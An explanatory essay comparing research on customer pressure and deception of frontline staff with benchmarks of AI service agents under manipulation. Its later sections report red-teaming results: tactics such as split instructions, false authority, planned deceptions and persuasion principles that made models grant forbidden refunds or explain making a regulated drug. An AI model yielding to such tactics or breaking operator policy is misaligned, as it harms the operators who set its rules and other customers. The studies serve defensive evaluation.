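# Customer pressure and deception of frontline staff, and which lessons apply to AI agents

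## The frontline worker between employer and customer

Frontline workers, such as shop assistants, bank tellers, call-center staff and help-desk technicians, are employees who deal directly with customers or callers and can grant or refuse their requests. The employer sets the rules but is usually absent when a customer asks for something. Most requests are routine, but some customers plead or threaten to get what the rules forbid, and a few lie about who they are or what happened. Companies now give some of the same work to AI systems that talk with customers and can issue refunds or change accounts. Whether a finding about human workers also applies to these systems depends on why it holds for people.

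### The three-party situation

Sociologists call the relationship between workers, managers and customers a "service triangle". Lopez reviewed a decade of research on it in *Workers, Managers, and Customers: Triangles of Power in Work Communities* (2010). Management wants staff to follow the rules so that service is efficient and consistent. But customers often have needs that staff can meet only by bending those rules, as Eddleston, Kidder and Litzky observed in *Who's the Boss?* (2002). Tips and commissions make it harder to choose between following the rules and satisfying the customer, because the customer is then paying the worker too.

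Marketing scholars call what the worker experiences role conflict. *Role Theory Approaches for Effectiveness of Marketing-Oriented Boundary Spanners*, by Singh and Saatcioglu, says it occurs when a worker believes that two people with a claim on them, such as the boss and a customer, expect incompatible things. The paper cites a 1993 meta-analysis of research on salespeople by Brown and Peterson, in which role conflict correlated at −0.33 with job satisfaction and at 0.28 with the inclination to quit. The correlation with job performance was only −0.07, so an employer who looks only at performance figures would see very little sign of role conflict.

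The employer takes part in the encounter only through rules that someone wrote earlier, without having met this customer. The customer can dispute those rules, but the employer is not there to respond.

### Why employers allow discretion

An employer could try to end the conflict by leaving the worker nothing to decide. In *Facing the Customer*, Bowen and Lawler (1991) call this the production-line approach, in which management designs the system and employees execute it. McDonald's scripted the whole exchange from the greeting to the thank-you, and Disney gave its ride operators a list of approved ad-libs. The approach is cheap and fast, and it works where customers' requests are predictable.

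Elsewhere employers give workers some discretion to decide cases without asking anyone. Bowen and Lawler use two examples to show why this is useful. A hotel guest wants to check in at 1:30 when check-in starts at 2:00. An airline passenger turns up on a Friday, fifteen minutes before departure, with a coupon valid from Monday to Thursday, and the plane has empty seats. An airline can't write instructions in advance for every situation that weather, breakdowns and passengers will create, and workers may not have time to find a supervisor. The company can also lose a customer by refusing a small favor.

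They also describe the drawbacks of the favor. It helps the person at the front of the line while everyone behind waits. Other customers may resent the special deal, and staff may give away too much. The worker also may not know why the rule exists. For example, the coupon could exclude Fridays because of an international fare agreement that the gate agent has never heard of.

The classic account of discretion is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. He studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with citizens face to face, and argued that their separate decisions add up to the policy the public actually gets. He gave three reasons why nobody can remove their discretion altogether. Many situations are too complicated for a set format. Many also call for a response to the particular person, because the public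 wants compassion from its agencies as well as impartiality. Finally, discretion supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker.

More rules do not necessarily reduce staff discretion. Welfare regulations in Lipsky's day were so long, and changed so often, that staff could apply them only selectively, which is itself a form of discretion. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to take staff judgment out of assigning apartments by adopting a rule that applicants would get offers only in the three housing projects with the highest vacancy rates. Staff still favored some applicants by telling them how to get their cases treated as emergencies, while other applicants' files went missing.

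Lipsky's clients mostly could not go to another welfare office or police force, so his account does not involve the fear of losing customers. His point about complicated cases still applies to a refund desk, though less strongly, and so does his remark about what clients believe. Customers have little to gain by pleading if they are sure that the clerk can change nothing, but they have a reason to keep trying if they suspect that the clerk could make an exception, and a better reason if they have watched someone else get one.

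### One late refund

In a 2023 Harvard Business Review article, Su Kyung Kim and Yujie Zhan give an example that illustrates most of the problem. A store accepts returns for 15 days, and a customer brings something back a few days late.

The clerk can refuse. That is the answer the rule calls for, and the clerk then has to face the customer's reaction to it.

A clerk can refund a late return without breaking any rule if the employer lets clerks make such exceptions. The hotel chain Ritz-Carlton, for example, lets every employee spend up to $2,000 per guest per day to solve a problem without asking a supervisor.

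A clerk can bend a rule to grant a customer a concession, meaning something the employer's rules do not allow. When the motive is to help the customer, researchers call this customer-oriented deviance. Often the worker describes the case so that it appears to fit the rule. A store clerk, for example, might record a working product as defective. Lipsky found what looks like another example in the hospitals of the US Veterans Administration, which could treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission. Doctors seem to have listed patients as awaiting admission when they needed treatment but no bed. When one hospital opened a proper outpatient program, it took in 148 patients in five months, and the awaiting-admission list fell from 122 to 73.

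Finally, the clerk can escalate the case to someone with more authority. This protects the clerk but takes time, and the supervisor may know less about the case than the clerk does.

The sales record may not show whether a clerk used an allowance or bent a rule, and it will not show why. Kim and Zhan distinguish workers who bend a rule because they want to help from workers who give in to a demanding customer to avoid a complaint, which usually counts in their appraisals. A concession is not always a loss. Kim and Zhan suggest that if many clerks keep breaking the 15-day rule for good reasons, the store may need a 30-day rule.

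### Pressure and deception

Customers can seek a concession in two ways. One is pressure, where the customer is honest about who they are and what happened, but pushes for the concession anyway. In one case from *EIBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle other people's emotions, a customer demands a full refund 35 days after buying something with a 14-day return window and threatens to leave bad reviews, but does not dispute the dates.

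The other is deception, which relies on a pretext, meaning a false identity or story that makes a request look legitimate. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), which tests AI agents on office tasks, includes a support ticket in which the customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund and a discount. If no one had agreed to this, the claim is a pretext. Social engineering is the general term for deceiving or manipulating people to get access, information or money.

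A clerk who gives a refund under pressure usually knows that it breaks the rule, and firmness helps in that case. A clerk who believes a false story can follow the rule exactly and still pay the wrong person. That clerk needs a way to check the story, because without one even a very firm clerk is easy to fool.

Callers sometimes combine pressure and deception, as when an impostor shouts at the clerk. The clerk may also be unable to tell which one is happening. A customer who pleads for an exception because a funeral made them miss the deadline is applying pressure, however gently, but the same plea is deception if they attended no funeral.

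### What an AI service agent is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An AI service agent is a language model that talks to customers and can act on accounts, orders or refunds. The operator is the company that deploys the agent and sets its instructions, and the user is the person talking to it. Such agents already work at scale. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes agents at the bank Nubank, whose developers test changes on simulated customers and then compare versions in live use.

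The operator writes the model's instructions in ordinary prose, in a block of text called the system prompt. It comes before the conversation and typically holds the company's policy and a description of the agent's job. A sample prompt in *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of retail sales, lists what an AI service representative may do: give guidance, offer an exchange, approve a refund that meets the policy's conditions, deny one that does not, or just listen. The list leaves out two of the human clerk's four answers, bending the rule and passing the case up.

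The model can access the order records only through tools, which are functions that the operator's software runs on request. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with simulated customers, the agent writes a tool's name and the necessary details on a separate line and receives a result that the customer does not see. For the late refund, the model would first request the order, and the software would return the purchase date as text. The model would then compare the date with the policy and either write a refusal to the customer or send a second request to the refund tool. The customer would receive the money only if the software carried out that second request.

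*τ-bench* (2024) is an earlier test built on this arrangement, with databases, tools, a written policy and a simulated user whose instructions the agent cannot see. It scores an agent largely on whether it made the correct changes to the database. The paper acknowledges that an agent can pass and still violate the policy, for instance by processing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed. An agent can also promise the customer something it cannot deliver, such as a goodwill credit in one task of *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, where no available tool can issue one.

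Developers have deliberately modeled the agent's position on the clerk's. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells the model to treat the operator like a relatively trusted employer and the user like a relatively trusted adult member of the public. It also notes that operators often do not follow conversations live, which makes them absent employers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar ranking, in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users carry different authority and the higher one prevails when they conflict. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares AI agents with customer service staff, whom outsiders may mislead or put under duress. Prompt injection is text written to make a language model act against the instructions it should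 follow.

These rankings describe intended behavior. Everything reaches the model as text, and the model puts the operator's text above the user's mostly because of its training. OpenAI states that its deployed models do not yet fully match its specification. It also says that no written framework can anticipate every case, and Lipsky wrote something similar about the police.

Discretion therefore survives when software replaces a clerk, though some of it moves to the people who design the system. Earlier office systems shifted it from large numbers of street-level bureaucrats to a few system designers and analysts, according to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025). An operator who writes one policy for every conversation centralizes decisions in the same way. But a policy written in prose still leaves the model to judge whether a scuffed shoe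 counts as defective, and an operator can give it more discretion than that. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a test of complaint handling, gave its agents a goodwill limit of $200 per case to approximate the authority of frontline staff.

A pilot run of *PersonaChatBench* with one model gives a first, weak hint that such room matters for AI agents as it does for people. The simulated customers' behavior changed the outcome only where the policy left room for it. The benchmark also includes only such cases, so its results describe 132 situations in which customers can have an influence, not customer service in general.

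### Testing whether a lesson carries over

An AI service agent, like a clerk, works between the employer and the customer, and some lessons about clerks follow from that position alone. For example, if the payment software enforces a spending cap, the cap limits the loss on a case regardless of why the worker gave in or whether the worker is a person. Other lessons depend on what people are like. Tips, for instance, lead a waiter to favor the customer because the waiter wants the money.

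A finding about frontline workers gives reason to expect the same result in AI agents if the agents share the property that produces it. If they lack that property, they may still behave the same way for another reason. For example, AI agents do not collect tips, but their training may have rewarded replies that people liked, and this might lead them to give in to customers. Only measurements on AI agents can settle whether it does.

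Six properties of frontline workers need testing in AI agents. The wish to help is the one agents are most likely to share, because developers train for something like it. Anthropic, for example, tells its model that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe one. It is an open question whether a model has anything like a clerk's fear of conflict with a customer, but researchers can measure whether it gives way when a user is angry. Software does not tire over a shift, but a long conversation gives the model more and more text to work from, and that could have effects of its own.

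Human workers have memory and colleagues without any effort by the employer, so both are easy to overlook. A clerk may recognize the customer who tried the same story yesterday, and can ask the person at the next register for advice. An AI agent knows only as much about earlier conversations as the operator's software supplies, and it can ask a colleague only if the operator has arranged one. The last property is having something to gain or lose. A clerk has wages, perhaps tips, a record of complaints and a job to keep, and employers rely on all of these to enforce rules. An AI agent has no stable stake of its own in whether a refund goes through.

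## Why staff grant exceptions under customer pressure

A clerk who gives way to an honest but insistent customer usually does so despite knowing the rule. Research on service work offers four reasons. The clerk may want to help, find the complaint convincing, want the argument to end, or fear what an angry customer will do next. Several of these reasons can apply in one conversation, but most studies look at only one or two.

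### Bending rules to help

*Investigating Customer-Oriented Deviance (COD) from a frontline employee's perspective* (Leo and Russell-Bennett, 2012) draws on interviews with 22 frontline workers to identify three kinds of customer-oriented deviance: changing a procedure for the customer's benefit, departing from what the company wants staff to say, and giving away the employer's resources. QUT's *Bending the rules to help customers*, a summary of later research at an Australian university, gives as examples of rule-bending a refund without proof of purchase and a warning to a shopper that a garment is badly made. Inside FMCG, a retail trade publication, mentions extra time and free products. The garment warning gives the customer information rather than money, so not all findings about customer-oriented deviance concern refunds.

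The interviews also revealed several reasons why staff grant exceptions. Some workers like taking risks, have an aptitude for service or feel a moral duty to help others. It also matters whether the worker has anything to give, how good their relationship with the customer is, whether the problem seems legitimate, and whether bending the rule would avoid a hassle. A poor service climate or the prospect of rewards from the employer can also lead staff to grant exceptions. Twenty-two interviews are enough to show that these reasons exist, but too few to show how common each one is.

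*Developing a multidimensional scale of customer-oriented deviance (COD)* (Leo and Russell-Bennett, 2014) reports a larger test, using two samples totaling 616 frontline workers in retail and hospitality. Empathy was one of the main predictors of customer-oriented deviance, along with willingness to take risks, job autonomy, and role conflict between boss and customer.

Mortimer and Wang (2021), in *Examining the drivers of deviant service adaption in fashion retailing*, asked 390 sales associates in an anonymous online survey why they bent rules. They did so partly to help customers and partly for their own sake, such as to save time or win recognition. About half had been with their employer for seven years or more, and they reported consistently weaker motives than newer colleagues but did not differ significantly in how much they bent the rules. Perhaps experienced staff do it out of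 habit, but Mortimer and Wang surveyed each person only once, so their results cannot show how anyone changed over the years.

Workers who want to help need little pressure to grant an exception. The customer only has to make the need clear, which pleading does well.

### Believing the complaint

However, most workers want to help only customers whose problem is real, which is why legitimacy came up in the 22 interviews. The customer therefore has to convince them that the problem is real.

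Khantimirov's *Three Essays on Opportunistic Claiming Behavior in a Services Setting* (2015) treats a complaint as a customer's attempt to persuade a clerk. Marketing scholars usually study how sellers persuade buyers, but Khantimirov reverses the roles, drawing on the Persuasion Knowledge Model of Friestad and Wright, who pointed out that people move back and forth between persuading and being the target. If the theory also holds when the customer is the one persuading, the clerk should respond to the content of the complaint but also rely on shortcuts, such as whether the customer seems trustworthy or looks attractive, as a buyer does when listening to a sales pitch.

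Clerks most need shortcuts when they cannot check the facts. A clerk can test a TV remote that a customer returns as broken by pressing the buttons, but cannot test whether the pillows were uncomfortable for a hotel guest who wants a free night.

Khantimirov surveyed 102 employees of five US hotels, who were all authorized to resolve problems themselves. Each recalled a memorable complaint from the past three months that they considered opportunistic, meaning that the guest was exploiting a service failure for financial gain. None of these guests asked for more than $300, and about 55% wanted between $20 and $100. Employees thought the complaint made more sense if the guest seemed trustworthy (a regression coefficient of 0.53) or attractive (0.52), or if the failure was more serious (0.28). They were more likely to grant complaints that made more sense to them.

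So a guest's looks counted for about as much as apparent trustworthiness. But the employees rated the guest, the complaint and their own decision from memory. An employee who paid a guest may later remember that guest as more believable, because that makes the payment easier to justify.

The same employees estimated that about 23% of the complaints they received were opportunistic. *Unfounded Versus Dishonest Complaints* (Joosten and Horváth, 2025) questions such estimates because a valid complaint might mean that staff or their employer did something wrong, which gives staff a reason to think the customer is cheating. The study instead used 226 case files from a Dutch arbitration service for disputes about home furnishings, where an independent expert inspects the product. In 116 of the files (51%), at least one complaint had no factual basis. Of the 601 individual complaints, 217 (36%)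 were unfounded.

Many of these customers were probably sincere. In 111 of the 217 unfounded complaints, the customer had mistaken a normal characteristic of the product for a fault, typically in good faith. Joosten and Horváth give the example of a buyer who is convinced that the firm installed a kitchen in the wrong color, when only the showroom lighting was different. In another 76 complaints, customers exaggerated a problem, and it was unclear whether they were being dishonest. The researchers considered dishonesty typical only in the remaining 30, where customers blamed the firm for something that was not its fault.

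These disputes were worth €6,600 on average and had already gone to arbitration, so we can infer little from the percentages about an ordinary refund desk. But a clerk who judges complaints by the customer's manner would still struggle with the kitchen buyer, because someone who honestly believes a baseless claim will not look or sound like a liar.

### Ending the argument

Some workers grant claims without being convinced they are legitimate. In the hotel survey, employees who disliked conflict or had a stronger wish to please customers were more likely to grant the claim, even after controlling for how legitimate the complaint seemed. Khantimirov had also expected these two traits to change how much legitimacy mattered, but found no evidence of this, possibly because the sample was too small.

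In the fashion survey, by contrast, associates who wanted to avoid conflict and emotional labor (the effort of managing one's feelings at work) tended to stick to scripts and procedures, according to QUT. The researchers had not expected this, but it makes sense, because a clerk who can point to company policy does not have to defend a personal decision. Associates did bend rules to save time.

The surveys covered different situations, which may explain the disagreement. The hotel employees recalled one particular guest who wanted money. The fashion associates described how they generally work, and most conversations in a clothes shop involve no dispute. People who dislike conflict may keep to the rules until a customer objects and then give in, though neither survey tested this.

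The customer's manner also affects whether staff grant exceptions. J. N. Halm's newspaper column *Fuzzy II (cont'd)* describes a 2012 survey of US retail employees about requests that fall slightly outside company policy. Employees were more likely to say yes to friendly customers. They were less likely to agree when customers were domineering, because they began to see the request as less legitimate. Shouting still works sometimes, so other factors must also matter.

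### What anger wins

Four studies in *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease* (Glikson, Rees and colleagues, 2019) found that whether the angriest customer gets the most depends on who handles the complaint.

In an initial survey, fifty people with customer service experience, recruited through the online platform Mechanical Turk, recalled the last time a customer got angry with them over a service failure and rated how angry the customer seemed. The average was 4.4 out of 5. Incidents from months or years earlier averaged 4.85, compared with 3.92 for those from the last few weeks. Milder episodes may fade from memory, which is a reason for caution about any study in which workers recall a memorable customer.

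In the second study, 157 business students in Israel and Singapore played the part of a bank employee. They read the company's policy on complaints and a list of five recent payments to unhappy customers, from $200 to $1,200, with $5,520 left in the fund. Then they read a complaint from a man who thought his 1.3% quarterly commission was too high. In one version, he was "very displeased" and asked the bank to lower the fee and compensate him. The other version had almost the same content, but with many exclamation marks, the words "How dare you!" and a demand for immediate compensation. Each student was randomly assigned one version, wrote a short reply and decided how much to pay.

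The furious version won about twice as much as the milder one in Israel. In Singapore it won about a third as much.

| Participants | Average award, milder anger | Average award, intense anger |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Israel | $132 | $259 |
| Students in Singapore | $218 | $76 |
| US MBA students, low power distance | $67 | $129 |
| US MBA students, high power distance | $166 | $87 |
| US service workers, told that customers could not harm them | $27.72 | $20.62 |

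The researchers picked these countries because they differ in power distance, which is how far people accept inequalities of power and status as legitimate or unavoidable. It is low in Israel and high in Singapore. The researchers argued that people who accept hierarchy tend to see an outburst as bad behavior and give less in response, while people who don't see rank as fixed are more likely to take it as a challenge to their own standing, feel threatened, and pay more.

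Israel and Singapore differ in other ways, so the third study measured power distance in individuals. More than a week before the task, 131 MBA students at a US university answered questions about, for example, whether employees should disagree with management decisions. They then handled the same bank complaint. As in the two countries, students with low power distance, who accepted hierarchy less, gave more to the furious customer, and those with high power distance gave him less. Students' ratings of the customer supported the proposed explanation. The effect of anger on the award was explained by how threatening the customer seemed to students with low power distance, and by how polite and respectful he seemed to those with high power distance. The results held when the researchers controlled for how badly the students thought the bank had treated him.

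The two reactions nearly cancel out. Across all students, the correlation between anger intensity and the amount awarded was 0.03 in the second study and 0.01 in the third. A company that looked only at averages would conclude that customers' anger has no effect on its staff.

The researchers measured threat by asking the MBA students whether the customer was threatening, likely to harm the company's reputation, and likely to tell others about the complaint. Only the first question could be about the employee's own safety or comfort. A student who gave high ratings may therefore have felt intimidated, or may have calmly decided that paying the customer was cheaper than bad publicity.

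The fourth study tried to remove the threat. Its participants were 65 US service workers who averaged nearly eight years of experience and, as a group, were low in power distance. They read a notice that customers of this firm could not harm staff and that staff did not feel threatened, then considered a complaint about a $30 overdraft fee. This time the milder complaint won more. Glikson and colleagues conclude that managers can reduce the effect of intense anger by making employees feel protected.

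That is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Every participant read the notice, so there was no comparison group without it. The scenario, the sums and the type of participant had also changed, and any of these could have contributed to the reversal. None of the experiments included a calm customer, so they compare more anger with less anger and cannot show whether anger works better than politeness. The participants were also spending imaginary money and answering a written complaint rather than a customer in person.

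An employee who feels threatened may also retaliate. In *Complaints as starting point for vicious cycles in customer–employee-interactions* (Traut-Mattausch, Wagner and colleagues, 2015), 58 students in Munich imagined working for an airline. A customer refused to pay a fee for changing a booking and complained about it either neutrally or aggressively. The students then rated, from 1 to 6, how much they would like to give an apologetic reply and one that blamed and belittled the customer. The aggressive complaint raised the rating of the belittling reply from 1.97 to 3.36 but hardly changed that of the apologetic one. The students also thought less of the aggressive customer and of the information the customer gave. The researchers think that such a complaint hurts the employee's self-esteem and that looking down on the customer helps to restore it.

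The Munich students did not decide whether to waive the fee, so some might have insulted the customer and still waived it. But the experiment suggests that an employer should not assume a clerk who feels attacked will become generous.

### Anger and mistakes

Angry customers can also make a clerk worse at the job. *When customers exhibit verbal aggression, employees pay cognitive costs* (Rafaeli, Erez and colleagues, 2012) reports four experiments. People who faced verbally aggressive customers remembered less of what the customers had asked for. Among employees of a mobile phone company, aggression impaired recognition memory and working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The effect was weaker in people who could take another person's perspective. Aggression also lowered the quality of the work, particularly when the aggressive customer had high status.

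Even brief hostile encounters had an effect, apart from the burnout that repeated rudeness can cause. *Eliminating Service Errors from Hostile Customer Encounters* (2012), from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, describes the experiments with university students in Israel and England, who did much worse after several aggressive customers in a row. One of the researchers, Rellie Derfler-Rozin, points out that an employee often has to listen and show empathy while doing a complex computer task.

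These experiments measured memory and performance, not whether staff made concessions. A rattled clerk could easily forget to check the purchase date and give a refund the rules forbid, but could also overlook a valid exception and wrongly refuse a refund. It is therefore hard to say whether aggressive customers gain from the mistakes they cause.

*Cognitive and Emotional Load Influence Response Time of Service Agents* (Rafaeli, Altman and Yom-Tov, 2019) analyzed 145,995 customer service chats and found that employees took longer to respond when customers presented more information or more emotion. Data from real workplaces are much better evidence than role play that customers' emotions affect staff, but this finding is about response time. Field data on how much money angry customers get are scarce. A company with chat records could fill part of this gap by comparing the tone of each conversation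 with the refund that followed.

### When a broken rule helps the employer

Employers may still want staff to grant some exceptions, because some rules don't suit every case and a refusal can lose a customer.

Mortimer, Fazal-e-Hasan and Strebel (2021), in *Examining the consequences of customer-oriented deviance in retail*, argue that bending the rules for customers can also improve workers' relationship with their employer. In their survey of 390 frontline workers, those who bent the rules more tended to rate their own service higher, including its reliability and empathy, and this higher rating was associated with more commitment to the organization. The fashion study also surveyed 390 workers, so the two papers may share a sample. The bigger weakness is that workers rated their own service, and someone who has just broken a rule to help a customer is likely to think that the customer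 got good service.

Commitment to the employer also differed by type of deviance. QUT reports that associates who departed from scripts about the products tended to be more committed. Telling a customer that a jacket will not last, for example, may be part of taking pride in the job. Associates who spoke out of turn about the company tended to be less committed, and complaining to customers about head office more likely suggests that the worker is unhappy there.

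Customers can respond well when an employee breaks a rule. *Achieving favourable customer outcomes through employee deviance* (Boukis, 2023) links favorable responses to exchanges in which the employee broke the rules and the customer took part. According to the model in *The consequences of customer-oriented constructive deviance in luxury-hotel restaurants* (2020), bending the rules makes customers grateful but also makes employees feel guilty.

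Exceptions also have drawbacks. Customers who get no special deal resent them, and dishonest staff can use the freedom to make them as cover for giving goods to friends. If the rule is bad, a clerk who tells management can help every customer, not only the one at the counter.

The strongest objection is to exceptions that customers win by being unpleasant. A refund costs the store the same whether the clerk gave it out of sympathy or to stop the shouting, but a refund given to stop the shouting can teach the customer that shouting works. Glikson and colleagues warn that paying more for intense anger may encourage customers to show more of it. Khantimirov similarly argues that a customer whose opportunistic claim succeeds may try again, and that others who watch may copy the method. An employer who wants flexible staff therefore has reason to care about why they make exceptions, as well as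 how many.

### Which routes depend on feelings

The routes to a concession require different things of the worker, and some would work on a person who never felt afraid or upset.

- The wish to help needs no discomfort at all. A perfectly calm worker who wants customers to get what they need can still give in to a good plea.
- A plausible complaint works through belief. A worker who wants to help people with real problems, and who accepts the customer's account, has all the reason they need. Liking the customer is a feeling, and it can make the account easier to accept.
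- Giving in to end an argument depends on finding the argument unpleasant. Bending a rule to save time does not.
- Mistakes under verbal abuse seem to depend on the abuse distracting or upsetting the worker.
- Giving in to intimidation depends on fear. But a worker who only wants to protect the employer's reputation could pay an angry customer without being afraid of anything.

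## Whether AI service agents yield to the same pressure

A clerk can give in to a customer without being frightened or upset, so an AI service agent might do the same whether or not it has feelings. To test whether agents give in, researchers provide a language model with a company's policy and have a customer, usually played by a second model, ask for something the policy forbids. They then count how often the customer gets it.

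That count can mislead because it combines different failures. The agent may have misread the rule, obeyed an instruction that the customer slipped into a message, or applied the rule correctly at first and then dropped it because the customer kept arguing. Only the last resembles a clerk giving way under pressure, so the most useful tests compare how the agent treats customers who push and customers who simply ask.

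### What one message can win

In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) tested five models in ten service settings, from airline support to a second-hand marketplace. Zhang instructed the agent for an online shop, for example, to be agreeable and empathetic but not to override policy or create discounts. Each model answered 100 scripts in which customers sought benefits they were not entitled to. Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far it went along with the customer, and Zhang counted a 4 or 5 as a success for the customer.

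Customers' success varied widely by setting. They succeeded in about 56% of attempts with airline support and 28% with a hotel front desk. The rate was roughly 13–17% for the bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline, and 2–6% for the housing service, healthcare portal and second-hand marketplace. If Zhang divided the 100 scripts evenly, each setting had only ten, so the airline's poor result may be due as much to its ten scripts as to the setting itself.

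The models also differed, even after Zhang adjusted for the setting and the judge.

| Model | Customer success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so greater capability did not guarantee more resistance to pressure. Both judge models were also tested, so they graded some of their own replies.

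Zhang's benchmark mainly tests prompt injection and is less informative about ordinary customer pressure, because most of its tactics have little in common with pleading or shouting. The most successful tactic, at 26%, split a forbidden instruction into harmless-looking pieces and got the model to put them together. Messages that ended with high-pressure demands or constraints, the closest tactic to an insistent customer, succeeded 19% of the time. Role play and disguised text each succeeded 12% of the time, and direct attempts to override the agent's instructions 10%.

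Zhang also scored only the first reply, so a customer who was refused could not try again, although human staff usually make concessions after repeated requests. The model rankings may not hold in longer conversations either. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from the networking company Cisco, found that models ranked differently in single-message tests than in tests with many messages.

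### Persuasion that works on people

The psychologist Robert Cialdini is known for seven principles of persuasion. People are more likely to agree to a request that comes from an authority or someone they like, or that fits something they have already agreed to (commitment). They also tend to return favors (reciprocity), to want what is scarce, to do what others do (social proof), and to help members of their own group (unity).

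Cialdini helped test these principles on GPT-4o mini in *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. They paired each persuasive prompt with a control prompt of similar length, tone and context, and ran every prompt 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. The model complied with 33.3% of the control requests and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (Schneier, 2025) reports similar increases for both requests, from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug.

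Appeals to authority had a particularly strong effect. Fortune (2025) reports that the model explained how to make the drug in 5% of control conversations, but in 95% of conversations where the user claimed that a famous AI researcher had said the model would help.

Newer models resist persuasion better. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), by the same team, covers 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason in writing before they answer. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, and all seven principles had an effect.

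| Principle | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% |

Meincke and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the prompts. Some prompts also set up small fictional scenes. Knowledge at Wharton reports that changing the person asking from a stranger to the model's "sister" was enough on its own to raise Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with a request about a steroid from 6% to 66%. A real customer cannot easily establish that kind of relationship with a service agent. The smaller overall increase in 2026 is also not a reliable measure of progress, because the requests changed along with the models.

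None of these models was working for an employer. They refused because of their developers' safety training, whereas a service agent refuses a late refund because of a policy in its prompt. The experiments show that social cues can change what a model agrees to do, but they don't measure how many extra refunds a service agent would grant as a result.

### Asking again after a refusal

To find out whether AI service agents yield to the same pressure, we need tests in which the customer can persist. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, 2025) took 20 airline requests from *τ-bench* that would break the airline's policy. They ran each request four times, in conversations of up to 30 turns, and counted an attempt as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action. GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer.

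| How the customer behaved | Successes out of 80 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asked without a strategy | 34 | 42.5% |
| Kept insisting | 38 | 47.5% |
| Made escalating emotional appeals | 40 | 50.0% |
| Planned a deception around the policy | 56 | 70.0% |

Customers who just asked got what they wanted in 34 of the 80 conversations. Customers who insisted succeeded in only four more, and those who made emotional appeals in six more. With only 20 different requests, differences this small could easily be chance. So most of these failures probably happened because the agent failed to apply the rule, as a badly trained clerk might, and not because it gave in to pressure. Telling a false story made a much bigger difference than pleading.

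The type of rule also mattered. In a retail version, where the agent had to check the customer's identity before doing anything sensitive, GPT-4o never broke the rule when the customer had no strategy, and broke it in only 2.5% of conversations when the customer planned a deception. A rule that requires one particular step may be easier to apply than a set of conditions about fares and insurance.

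Nakash and colleagues found signs that persistence helps a dishonest customer. A customer whose false claim failed at first could often succeed by raising it again later in the conversation. But once the agent firmly refused or recognized what the customer was doing, the attempt was usually over.

A more recent test, *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used stronger models and more resourceful customers. In each of its 17 retail scenarios, a simulated customer wants something the store's policy explicitly forbids. The customer does not know the policy, but has a plausible story and a list of tactics to work through as the agent refuses, including urgency, claims of authority, complaints about inconvenience and demands for a manager. For comparison, the model that simulated this customer also played one with the same goal and facts but no prescribed tactics.

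| Agent | No prescribed tactics | Story and escalating tactics | Story and tactics, after an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8% | 47.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 22.9% | 48.4% | 63.7% |

Not all of these failures were concessions. In many scenarios the customer eventually accepts a permitted alternative, and an agent that resisted every tactic but did not carry out the alternative also failed. The failure rates are therefore an upper bound on the share of conversations that ended in a concession.

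The tactics raised every agent's failure rate by 13 to 26 percentage points. In that test, the retail customers combined pressure with a story written for the situation. Insisting made little difference in the airline test, where customers repeated themselves or appealed to the agent's sympathy. Both results fit the idea that an agent gives way more readily to a customer who supplies a reason. Clerks are similar, since the hotel employees in Khantimirov's survey were more likely to grant complaints that made sense to them.

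Pai and Xian (2026), in *FraudBench*, offer a little more support. They tested four AI banking agents on nine scenarios that used false authority, urgency, secrecy and sympathy. The agents acted safely in 27 of 36 attempts. In scenarios where a customer tried to move money for someone else, which needs no pressure, they acted safely in only 5 of 36. They ran each scenario once per agent, so the individual scores are rough, but the gap between the two sets is too large to dismiss.

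### Friendliness and the wish to help

Failure rates rose by a further 17 percentage points on average when the customer began with a legitimate request (last column of the retail table). For example, a customer might first ask the agent to let a registered person collect an order, which the policy allows, and then make an unrelated and forbidden request about a gift card.

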